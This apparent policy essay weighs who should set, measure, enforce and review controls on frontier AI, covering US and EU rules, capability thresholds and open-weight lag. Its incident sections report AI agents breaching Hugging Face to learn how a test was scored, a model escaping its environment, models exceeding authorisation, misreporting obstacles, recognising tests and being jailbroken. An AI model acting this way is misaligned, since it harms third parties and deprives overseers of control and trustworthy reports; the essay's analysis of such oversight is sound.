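Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to lead federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to advise on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its report is therefore due at the start of February 2027. The force will also consider how to handle AI incidents better under existing powers.

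So far it is a committee that coordinates and advises. It will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026). But its first task is to keep the United States ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Someone with that task has a reason to doubt any finding that would slow down an American company. People who worry about dystopia may also be uneasy that the official in charge already runs the country's spy agencies.

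The president isn't independent of the industry either. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and advises Trump on AI, resigned from the company on 12 November during a scandal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. In August the administration had met the leading AI companies to decide how it would handle frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration kept the resulting rules from the public, which annoyed smaller laboratories. An executive that decides quickly and in private may be useful in an emergency, but outsiders can't tell whether its decisions protect them or its friends.

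Congress has more legitimacy but moves far more slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs oppose a special panel on AI because it would encroach on their jurisdiction.

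One of the pending bills, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would give one person clear authority to act, which the Accord doesn't. But the secretary would also decide what "imminent" means, while serving a president who wants to be first in AI.

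Several states have gone ahead:

- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- Illinois' SB 315 requires safety audits.
- California already had a law, SB 53, that makes large developers publish safety plans. Its SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with the people who check them. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to approve private bodies that would certify models, and AB 1405 as a register of AI auditors. Crowell & Moring report that new Californian laws, signed this autumn, set up a process for validating auditors.

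California's approach begins to answer Desai's question. But these states mostly let each developer write the plan it will be judged on, so an auditor may again be checking whether a company follows its own lax standard.

The federal executive has tried to stop some state AI legislation. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, was "unfixable", and the bill died. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a primary by more than two to one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross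 state lines, but he opposes a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, saying in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The strongest powers now in force belong to the European Commission, the European Union's executive. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would come too late for a model whose weights have already been published. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

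European legislators set one threshold themselves, writing into law a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company then has to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission can change the figure unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The FRONTIER Act, an American bill, uses 10^26, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European presumption but not the American bill.

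Companies can appeal the Commission's decisions to the EU's courts, and the Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. But a dismissal vote is a clumsy way for citizens to object to a single decision about a model, and citizens didn't elect the commissioners.

No international body has comparable powers. The United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI can publish assessments but can't order anyone to act on them. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for global coordination, Trump refused to slow down and Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". The United States and China have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may speed up warnings, but each government will still decide alone how to respond. A stronger body could stop a reckless project that its home government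 protects. It would also bring the world closer to the government without rivals that Caplan fears, so it would need narrow powers and a way for members to withdraw them.

### A few firms or a majority of voters

The democratic objection to the present arrangement is that a handful of companies are choosing risks for eight billion people, hardly any of whom had a say in who runs those companies. Even if the executives choose wisely, the rest of humanity cannot overrule them. Amodei accepts part of this objection, since one reason he wants pacing is to give society time to deliberate.

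Voters have begun to intervene. In one exit poll after the November elections, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. But a town that rejects a data centre mostly decides where the computers go, and has no vote on what the models may do.

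A citizens' assembly could deal with the larger question. Organisers choose members by lot, let them hear experts on all sides, and ask for a recommendation. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chairwoman began meeting in 2016 and in 2017 recommended allowing abortion. In a referendum the next year, 66 per cent of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. Eighteen months is far too slow for deciding whether to release a model, but reasonable for deciding how much liberty people would give up to make a pandemic less likely. On that question, an engineer's opinion counts no more than anyone else's.

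Majorities can also choose dystopia, or at least take a step toward it. In September 2016, 65.5 per cent of Swiss voters approved a law that let the intelligence service tap phones and break into computers. Frightened voters may go much further after an attack, especially if they expect the police to watch other people. A measure that makes 95 per cent of people feel a little safer and ruins the lives of the other 5 per cent can win easily.

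This is a reason to limit what a majority can do, and the Swiss law includes one such limit. The intelligence service needs approval from both a court and the government before it uses the most intrusive methods. The objection doesn't help the companies' case, because executives can also choose surveillance, without having to win a referendum. But it does mean that a vote shouldn't be final when it grants a power that could later be used to rig votes.

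### Four jobs for four bodies

Since every candidate has a serious weakness, it makes sense for different bodies to set the level of danger at which a control applies, measure the model, enforce the control, and review the decision. A body that both sets the level and measures the model can choose a test it expects to pass. A regulator that alone measures and enforces can find whatever danger would justify using its powers, and a body that reviews its own decisions will seldom find that it was wrong.

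A legislature should set the level, because the choice is mainly about values and there is time to make it in advance. A citizens' assembly could advise on how to weigh the two dangers. Independent evaluators should take the measurements, with the sort of access METR has at Anthropic. A regulator should enforce the level and be able to order a short pause the same day a measurement exceeds it. Courts should review the order within weeks and also hear complaints that the regulator failed to act. Developers would still supply most of the knowledge these bodies need.

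The current and proposed regimes fall short of this in different ways.

| Regime | Sets the level | Measures | Enforces | Reviews | Jobs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Company | Company and the auditor it picks | Company | Committee of the company's board | All four, largely within the company |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | METR can criticise in public but can't overrule | Setting and enforcing, with part of measuring |
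| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | President and chief of staff receive its report | None yet, because it only advises |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Congress in general words, the Secretary of Commerce in practice | Developers and independent auditors | Secretary of Commerce | Courts | Setting and enforcing |
| EU AI Act | Legislators, with changes by the Commission | Companies, and the Commission if it chooses | Commission | EU courts | Measuring and enforcing, with part of setting |
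| New York's RAISE Act | Developer, in its safety plan | Developer | State attorney general | Courts | Setting and measuring |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Developer, in its safety plan | Developer and auditors | State authorities | Courts | Setting, with part of measuring |
| California's SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, in its safety plan | Developer and auditors whom the state validates | State attorney general | Courts | Setting, with part of measuring |

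Separation adds handovers, which take time, and lets the four bodies blame one another when something goes wrong. It is also mostly nominal if one president appoints all the people or one company pays them. Measuring achieves little unless someone has to act on the result, a requirement missing from Suleyman's AI Audit Authority.

Some of these combined roles would be easy to separate. A regulator could assign evaluators to companies and pay them from an industry-wide levy, so that METR kept its access to Anthropic but Anthropic no longer chose its evaluator. Stopping developers from setting the acceptable level of danger is harder, because a legislature would first have to define that level in terms an evaluator can test.

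## What should trigger tighter controls, and would the warning come in time?

A legislature can define dangerous AI by the computing power used to train a model, by what the model can do in tests, or by harm that has already happened. A regulator can know the computing power before training starts and the test results before release, but learns of harm only afterwards. Later evidence is usually stronger but leaves less time to act.

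### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For most language models, it is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, just over the 10^25 threshold above which the EU presumes a systemic risk. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about a month. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 operations, which would take the same chips nine and a half months. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

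Two honest observers would calculate nearly the same figure for training compute, and the developer can calculate it before training begins. No other trigger settles so well what to measure and what level should bring tighter controls. A compute threshold also does not affect universities and small firms.

But the figure, like Suleyman's spending floor, measures effort, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less effort. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years, and soon afterwards a developer could produce it without crossing either threshold.

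Users can also get more out of a model after training by letting it work for longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on tests by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, that measured how long a hacking task would take a human expert if a model can complete it half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, that length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million, with no change in its training compute. Training compute is therefore a poor way to decide which models a regulator should restrict, though it is a good way to decide which developers to examine.

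### Tested ability

It makes sense to test models for the abilities people worry about. In 2023, AI companies began to adopt if-then commitments, under which a developer will take certain precautions before going further if its model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. People who disagreed about how soon dangerous AI would arrive could still agree on what to do if it did. The group that later became METR helped develop the idea. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds of this kind and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

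OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
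- The model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.

Under Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known types of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could help capable teams make new types that would do far more damage than past disasters.

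Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, rates models from low to critical on their ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and act autonomously. Senior executives decide whether to release a model with a high rating. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, though the company would decide what counts as sufficient.

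A test can prove that a model has an ability much more easily than it can prove that the model lacks it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for the British and American governments respectively. In July 2026 they gave Kimi K3, a Chinese model, ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company's network. It succeeded once, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If its true success rate is 10 per cent, there was a 35 per cent chance that all ten attempts would fail. At the same rate, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 99.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

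Models may also behave differently during tests. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs than before of recognising tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Tests can also miss abilities that testers haven't thought to look for.

### Incidents and the Hugging Face breach

An incident can reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for, and is hard to dismiss as speculation. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The drawback of relying on incidents, as with liability, is that somebody may already have been hurt. Near misses are therefore the most useful incidents, because they show what could happen without doing lasting damage.

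The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was close to a near miss. METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had joined in, and judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

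OpenAI hadn't rated any of the models involved as Critical. The capability threshold didn't capture the danger because the breach also depended on how the agents behaved and how well OpenAI contained them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitors hadn't covered every run in which models used tools.

OpenAI has since introduced a rule more precise than almost anything in its framework. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it's a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

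The rule specifies who decides, what they measure, when they must act and what they do, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It doesn't give an outsider the power to step in if the teams ignore the alarm, or specify what evidence would let the activity resume.

Even if everyone follows the rule, the pause could come up to an hour after the monitors notice something. In the earlier incident, the unreleased OpenAI model that posted its result on GitHub took about an hour to get out of its closed environment. The rule might have stopped it only minutes before it got out.

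### GPT-6 Astra, from doubt to release

On 7 August, while still dealing with the breach, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical capability threshold in cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the breach. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgement. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model with tools.

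This was a good use of a threshold because OpenAI had published the level long before Astra existed, and acted while it was unsure instead of waiting for proof. But the definition is loose enough that experts could disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It cited the breach and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons. No published threshold had required either pause. OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended, but it didn't say how much would be enough. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

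On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a private version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then set Astra to work on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found and exploited new flaws.

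OpenAI began to release Astra two days later. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and a small group of testers got the full abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests that people had disguised to get past its training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, so OpenAI added filters and monitoring. It judged that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, but did not set a maximum acceptable failure rate.

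The next table applies the six requirements to each step, with "partly" used as before.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who decides | Quantity | Level | Action | Check on abuse | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pause of Astra work below the new security bar | yes | partly | partly | yes | no | partly |
| 18 August | Disclosure of the training pause, with the largest run still on hold | yes | no | no | yes | no | partly |
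| 28 August | Restart of the large run | yes | partly | partly | yes | no | yes |
| 1 September | Critical rating | yes | partly | partly | yes | no | no |
| 3 September | Release with restricted hacking abilities | yes | partly | no | yes | no | partly |

OpenAI always had a decision-maker and an action, which is more than Suleyman's or Harris's proposals offered. But no step had an independent check, because OpenAI set the level, ran the main tests, chose the safeguards and judged whether they were good enough. Five days before the first announcement, the European Commission had gained the power to restrict a model, but OpenAI's framework gave no outsider a veto.

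The case is still evidence that if-then commitments can work, because a company in a close race delayed its best model at its own expense. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

### The model that OpenAI held back

Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and how it reported its work to users. These are faults of conduct, so the framework's capability levels did not determine the decision. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models again that month, after further incidents in which test versions reached outside platforms. It resumed training after cutting off the models' internet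 access.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. Infobae reports that in OpenAI's tests, the model left out obstacles more often when reporting on its work and, in early tests, was worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round its rules. OpenAI adjusted the refusals and is investigating the omissions. One of these problems closely resembles a fault that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. Without a published threshold for that fault, outsiders can't tell whether the new model passed a test that GPT-6.1 failed or OpenAI was less strict the second time.

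### Why triggers fail

AI tests cannot measure further gains in ability once models solve nearly every task. METR, whose method Lyptus Research borrowed, has called its results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. AISI had this problem in May, when two models completed nearly all of its longest narrow hacking tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

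AISI then spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with better defences and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

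The time it takes to build a test makes this hard to avoid. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend. Even at that rate, the length doubles while testers spend five months building a test. A regulator therefore has to make the test much too hard for today's models and accept that it won't register any progress for a while. Zero Energy also gave no gradual warning, since the success rate went from zero to 100 per cent between one generation of models and the next. It clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol from Astra, but it can't measure any improvement beyond Astra.

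Even when a result is clear, people who want to continue and people who want to stop can both find support in it. AISI gave the models only a goal and they found their own way to it, which sounds like OpenAI's second condition for Critical. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was defending the network, one of the standard Windows protections was off, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI still considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because more money or human guidance could improve them. In separate trials by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved, according to Infobae.

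Developers can also change the rule. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell short of what a model required. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported. This change is in tension with the commitments it signed in Seoul.

Anthropic argues, with some force, that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead, and the danger may be greater. But suppose a significant lead means six months and the three leading companies are within two months of one another. If all three adopt Anthropic's condition, none of them will pause, even if all three believe they should. So the condition allows them to race when they are close together, which is when racing is most dangerous. A promise to pause if the others do would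 better address the danger of stopping alone, and so would a law that binds them all.

OpenAI has left itself a similar way out. Since April 2025 its framework has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided it announces the change and judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. A rival may now have done so. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards against hacking between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but outsiders can download the model and repeat the tests. So far OpenAI has tightened its safeguards instead, adding to its restrictions on hacking requests in November.

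Rewriting a rule can strengthen it. OpenAI plans to extend its framework because the breach showed that capability levels weren't enough. A regulator should expect thresholds to need revision. The danger is that a company is free to move a threshold when its own model is about to cross it.

### Which evidence should be enough?

Since no single trigger is reliable, a government could use each one for a different purpose. Compute can determine which developers must submit to testing. Test results can determine which safeguards they need, and an incident can start a review of every company with similar models, including those that have had no incidents of their own. Within days of the Hugging Face breach, for example, a regulator could have asked every frontier developer whether its monitors covered all its training runs.

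The easier it is for a government to end a control, the less proof it should need to impose it. Doubt should be enough to justify a short delay in releasing a model. A good law would follow OpenAI's August decision and require developers to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if testers can't rule that out. This rule would also cover saturated tests, because testers can't rule out a higher level of capability when a model gets a perfect score. A permanent register of AI users should require strong evidence from several sources.

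Tightening controls in response to doubt burdens legitimate users, especially security staff. When OpenAI restricted Astra, it warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also says GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks. If the restrictions last too long, attackers may get comparable open models while many defenders are still waiting for access. A rule that tightens controls in response to doubt therefore needs a deadline by which someone must resolve the doubt or justify keeping the restrictions.

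### How long does the warning last?

The warning time for proliferation is roughly the gap between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first comparable open-weight model.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates the lag by matching open models with older closed ones of similar skill. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. The other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the narrow tasks. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

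OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. If the same lag holds, open-weight models with comparable hacking abilities will appear between early January and early April 2027.

AISI warned that its July estimate couldn't show whether open models would keep up with the large jumps closed models had made since April. GLM-5.3 soon provided a partial test. Fasano and colleagues compare its ability to build complete attacks with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced by Anthropic in April and was one of the models behind those jumps. The comparison suggests a lag of four or five months. Zhipu's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, are less clear. GLM-5.3 slightly beat the newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5 per cent against 83.8) but was well behind on ExploitBench (54.4 per cent against 78.0).

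Other estimates are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Lyptus Research put the gap at about 5.7 months. In June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, estimated it at five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). Most recently, on 1 December, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cited AISI reporting of a lag of four to six months.

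| Estimate | Lag | When open weights would match GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Early January to early April 2027 |
| Strait, in Figueiredo | 5 to 7 months | Early February to early April 2027 |
| Barry | 6 to 7 months | Early March to early April 2027 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 5.7 months | Late February 2027 |
| Haigh, in Help Net Security | 4 to 6 months | Early January to early March 2027 |

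Strait's and Haigh's figures also come from AISI, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. Haigh expects comparable open models "during 2027", which sensibly allows for the uncertainty. All five estimates concern hacking, and the lag for biology could be quite different.

The real warning could also be shorter, and if someone stole Astra's weights, there would be no lag. An attacker also may not need a model as reliable as the best closed ones. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts in the spring, while Kimi K3 completed it in only one in ten in July. But AISI estimates that a full attempt with an open model such as GLM-5.2 costs about $46. At that price, ten attempts with a model as good as Kimi K3 would cost less than $500 and have about a two-in-three chance of at least one success.

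Legislation takes much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules on general-purpose models from August 2026, more than five years later, or nine to sixteen times the lag. The comparison is a little unfair because the original proposal had no such rules, but the power to enforce them still came 32 months after negotiators agreed on them in December 2023. California's SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months, which would still have been too slow.

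A regulator could also use up most of the warning time by waiting for certainty. AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, three months after OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical. A government that waited for this independent confirmation would have had one to four months left before the estimated arrival of comparable open weights. That is enough time to use existing powers, but hardly enough to pass a law. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety checks. Because published weights can't be recalled, those two weeks were the last chance to act on the model's weak safeguards.

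Four to seven months can still be very useful to defenders who are ready. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But attackers can tell from a published fix where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use fixes for the Firefox browser to build attacks before the update reached users. Haigh wants organisations to install fixes within hours instead of days, which will be difficult for a hospital that has to take a machine out of use to update it.

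## How would a slide toward authoritarian control be noticed?

The European and Californian compute thresholds, and those that OpenAI and Anthropic have set for dangerous abilities, all mark when to tighten controls on AI. A policy that also aims to avoid dystopia needs thresholds at which somebody has to loosen a control, such as an amount of surveillance or a concentration of power, but none of these rules sets one.

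The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing a way to notice such a slide. It bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places, and the Commission must review the list of bans every year. But no measurement of how much power a control gives governments would require the Commission to ease it. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, which would matter a great deal in such a slide. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but it defines those risks by deaths, injuries and property damage, so it would not protect an engineer who reported that officials were using a model to track the opposition.

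For decades, political scientists have scored countries on how authoritarian they are, and a legislature could use those scores if they were precise enough and arrived soon enough. This weakens one excuse for the gap, which is that nobody can measure tyranny the way an engineer counts operations.

### What the democracy indices measure

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, scores 179 countries on several scales from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index covers the quality of elections, basic freedoms, and how strongly parliament, the courts and the rule of law constrain the executive. The scores come mostly from experts on each country. For example, someone who studies German courts might rate how far the government complies with their rulings. Typically five or more experts rate each item separately, and a statistical model combines their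 answers and corrects for disagreement. A large fall in a score therefore usually means that several experts independently judged that conditions had worsened.

The American organisation Freedom House scores countries out of 100, using 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties, and labels them Free, Partly Free or Not Free. According to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026), outside analysts draft the scores from news reports, research and local contacts. Specialists then vet the drafts and agree on the final scores with Freedom House staff.

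V-Dem and Freedom House agree that the United States became less free in 2025, but disagree on how much. V-Dem lowered the country's liberal democracy score from 0.75 to 0.57, its largest one-year fall since 1789. The country dropped from 20th place to 51st and lost its status as a liberal democracy (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Democracy Report 2026*). In Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), the United States lost 3 points and scored 81 out of 100. This was its lowest score since Freedom House began publishing results on that scale in 2002, but the country was still rated Free.

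Suppose a law required the government to give up an AI surveillance power whenever the country's score fell by at least 10 per cent in one year. The government would have to act if the law used V-Dem's score, which fell by 24 per cent, but not if it used Freedom House's, which fell by less than 4 per cent. The scores probably differ partly because V-Dem's index gives weight to checks and balances, where its experts saw the most damage. Their score for Congress as a constraint on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61.

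V-Dem's figures are also uncertain. Its low and high estimates for the United States in 2025 are 0.51 and 0.62. Even the high estimate is far below the earlier score of 0.75, so the fall is hard to doubt, but a smaller fall, such as from 0.75 to 0.70, could easily be noise. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, which can change earlier scores, so a government might act on a fall that later disappears from the data.

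The same data can also support different headlines. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries moving toward autocracy and 18 toward democracy, and calculate that the average person's level of democracy is back where it was in 1978. When V-Dem's steering committee released the dataset, it pointed out that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. Both statements can be true because several of the countries becoming less democratic have huge populations. If every country counts equally, the average is back to its 1995 level.

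### How late the figures arrive

V-Dem scores the situation in each country as it stood on 31 December. Its report on 2025 came out on 17 March 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), and Freedom House also published that month. An event from December 2025 therefore took about three months to reach the indices, and one from January 2025 took about fourteen. That January, President Trump dismissed the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of at least 17 federal agencies. Newspapers reported this within a day or so, but V-Dem could not have included it in a published score until March 2026.

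Changes in how elections are conducted take even longer to show up, because V-Dem rates them only in election years. Its 2025 score for the United States is therefore based partly on the November 2024 vote. The November 2026 midterms should first count in the report due in March 2027.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a government could tighten its controls in response to a new model and begin to abuse them before the next annual index is published. The indices also show the effects of surveillance, such as journalists no longer criticising the government, more clearly than its causes. Neither headline score includes a question about who controls the strongest AI models.

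| | Dangerous capability | Authoritarian control |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Training compute and tests of models | Expert scores of whole countries |
| Who measures | Developers, AISI, CAISI, METR | V-Dem, Freedom House |
| Level in the AI rules | 10^25 or 10^26 operations, "Critical" and similar ratings | None |
| Usual delay | None for compute, days to months for tests | About three to fourteen months |
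| What must follow | Risk assessments or stronger safeguards | Nothing |

The last row matters most because V-Dem issued a warning about the United States as strong as its method allows, and no AI rule required anyone to act on it.

### A map of the corridor drawn by language models

The indices measure how democratic a country is. To stay in Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor, state and society must be able to check each other, which isn't quite the same thing. Songhori (2026) tried to measure that balance directly in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how countries move through the corridor but never plot the paths, because scoring centuries of history takes an enormous amount of expert judgement. Songhori had four AI models do the scoring: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Qwen 2.5.

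Each model worked through a country's history a decade at a time, ending in 2020. It first listed the events and trends that had strengthened or weakened the state and society. It then scored both from 0 to 10, using written definitions and its own scores for earlier decades. A state score of 0 to 2 means the state has collapsed or doesn't exist, and a 9 or 10 means its power reaches into nearly all of society. The models handled about 1,600 requests, which took a few hours on one laptop and cost around $15.

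The models placed most of the twelve countries where the book would. Iran and China left the corridor after their revolutions, as the new state grew stronger than the society that had brought it to power. Chile left with the 1973 coup and began to return after 1990. Zambia was the main surprise. Songhori had expected a weak state, but the models placed the country inside the corridor, with scores of 5.8 for society and 6.0 for the state.

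Songhori then compared the results with V-Dem's using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two series rise and fall in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they move in opposite directions. Two series that both climb over 200 years will correlate strongly even if all their turning points differ, so comparing changes from one decade to the next is less misleading. The table shows the correlation of these changes for Claude Opus 4.8. It also shows the four models' agreement with one another about the changes, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

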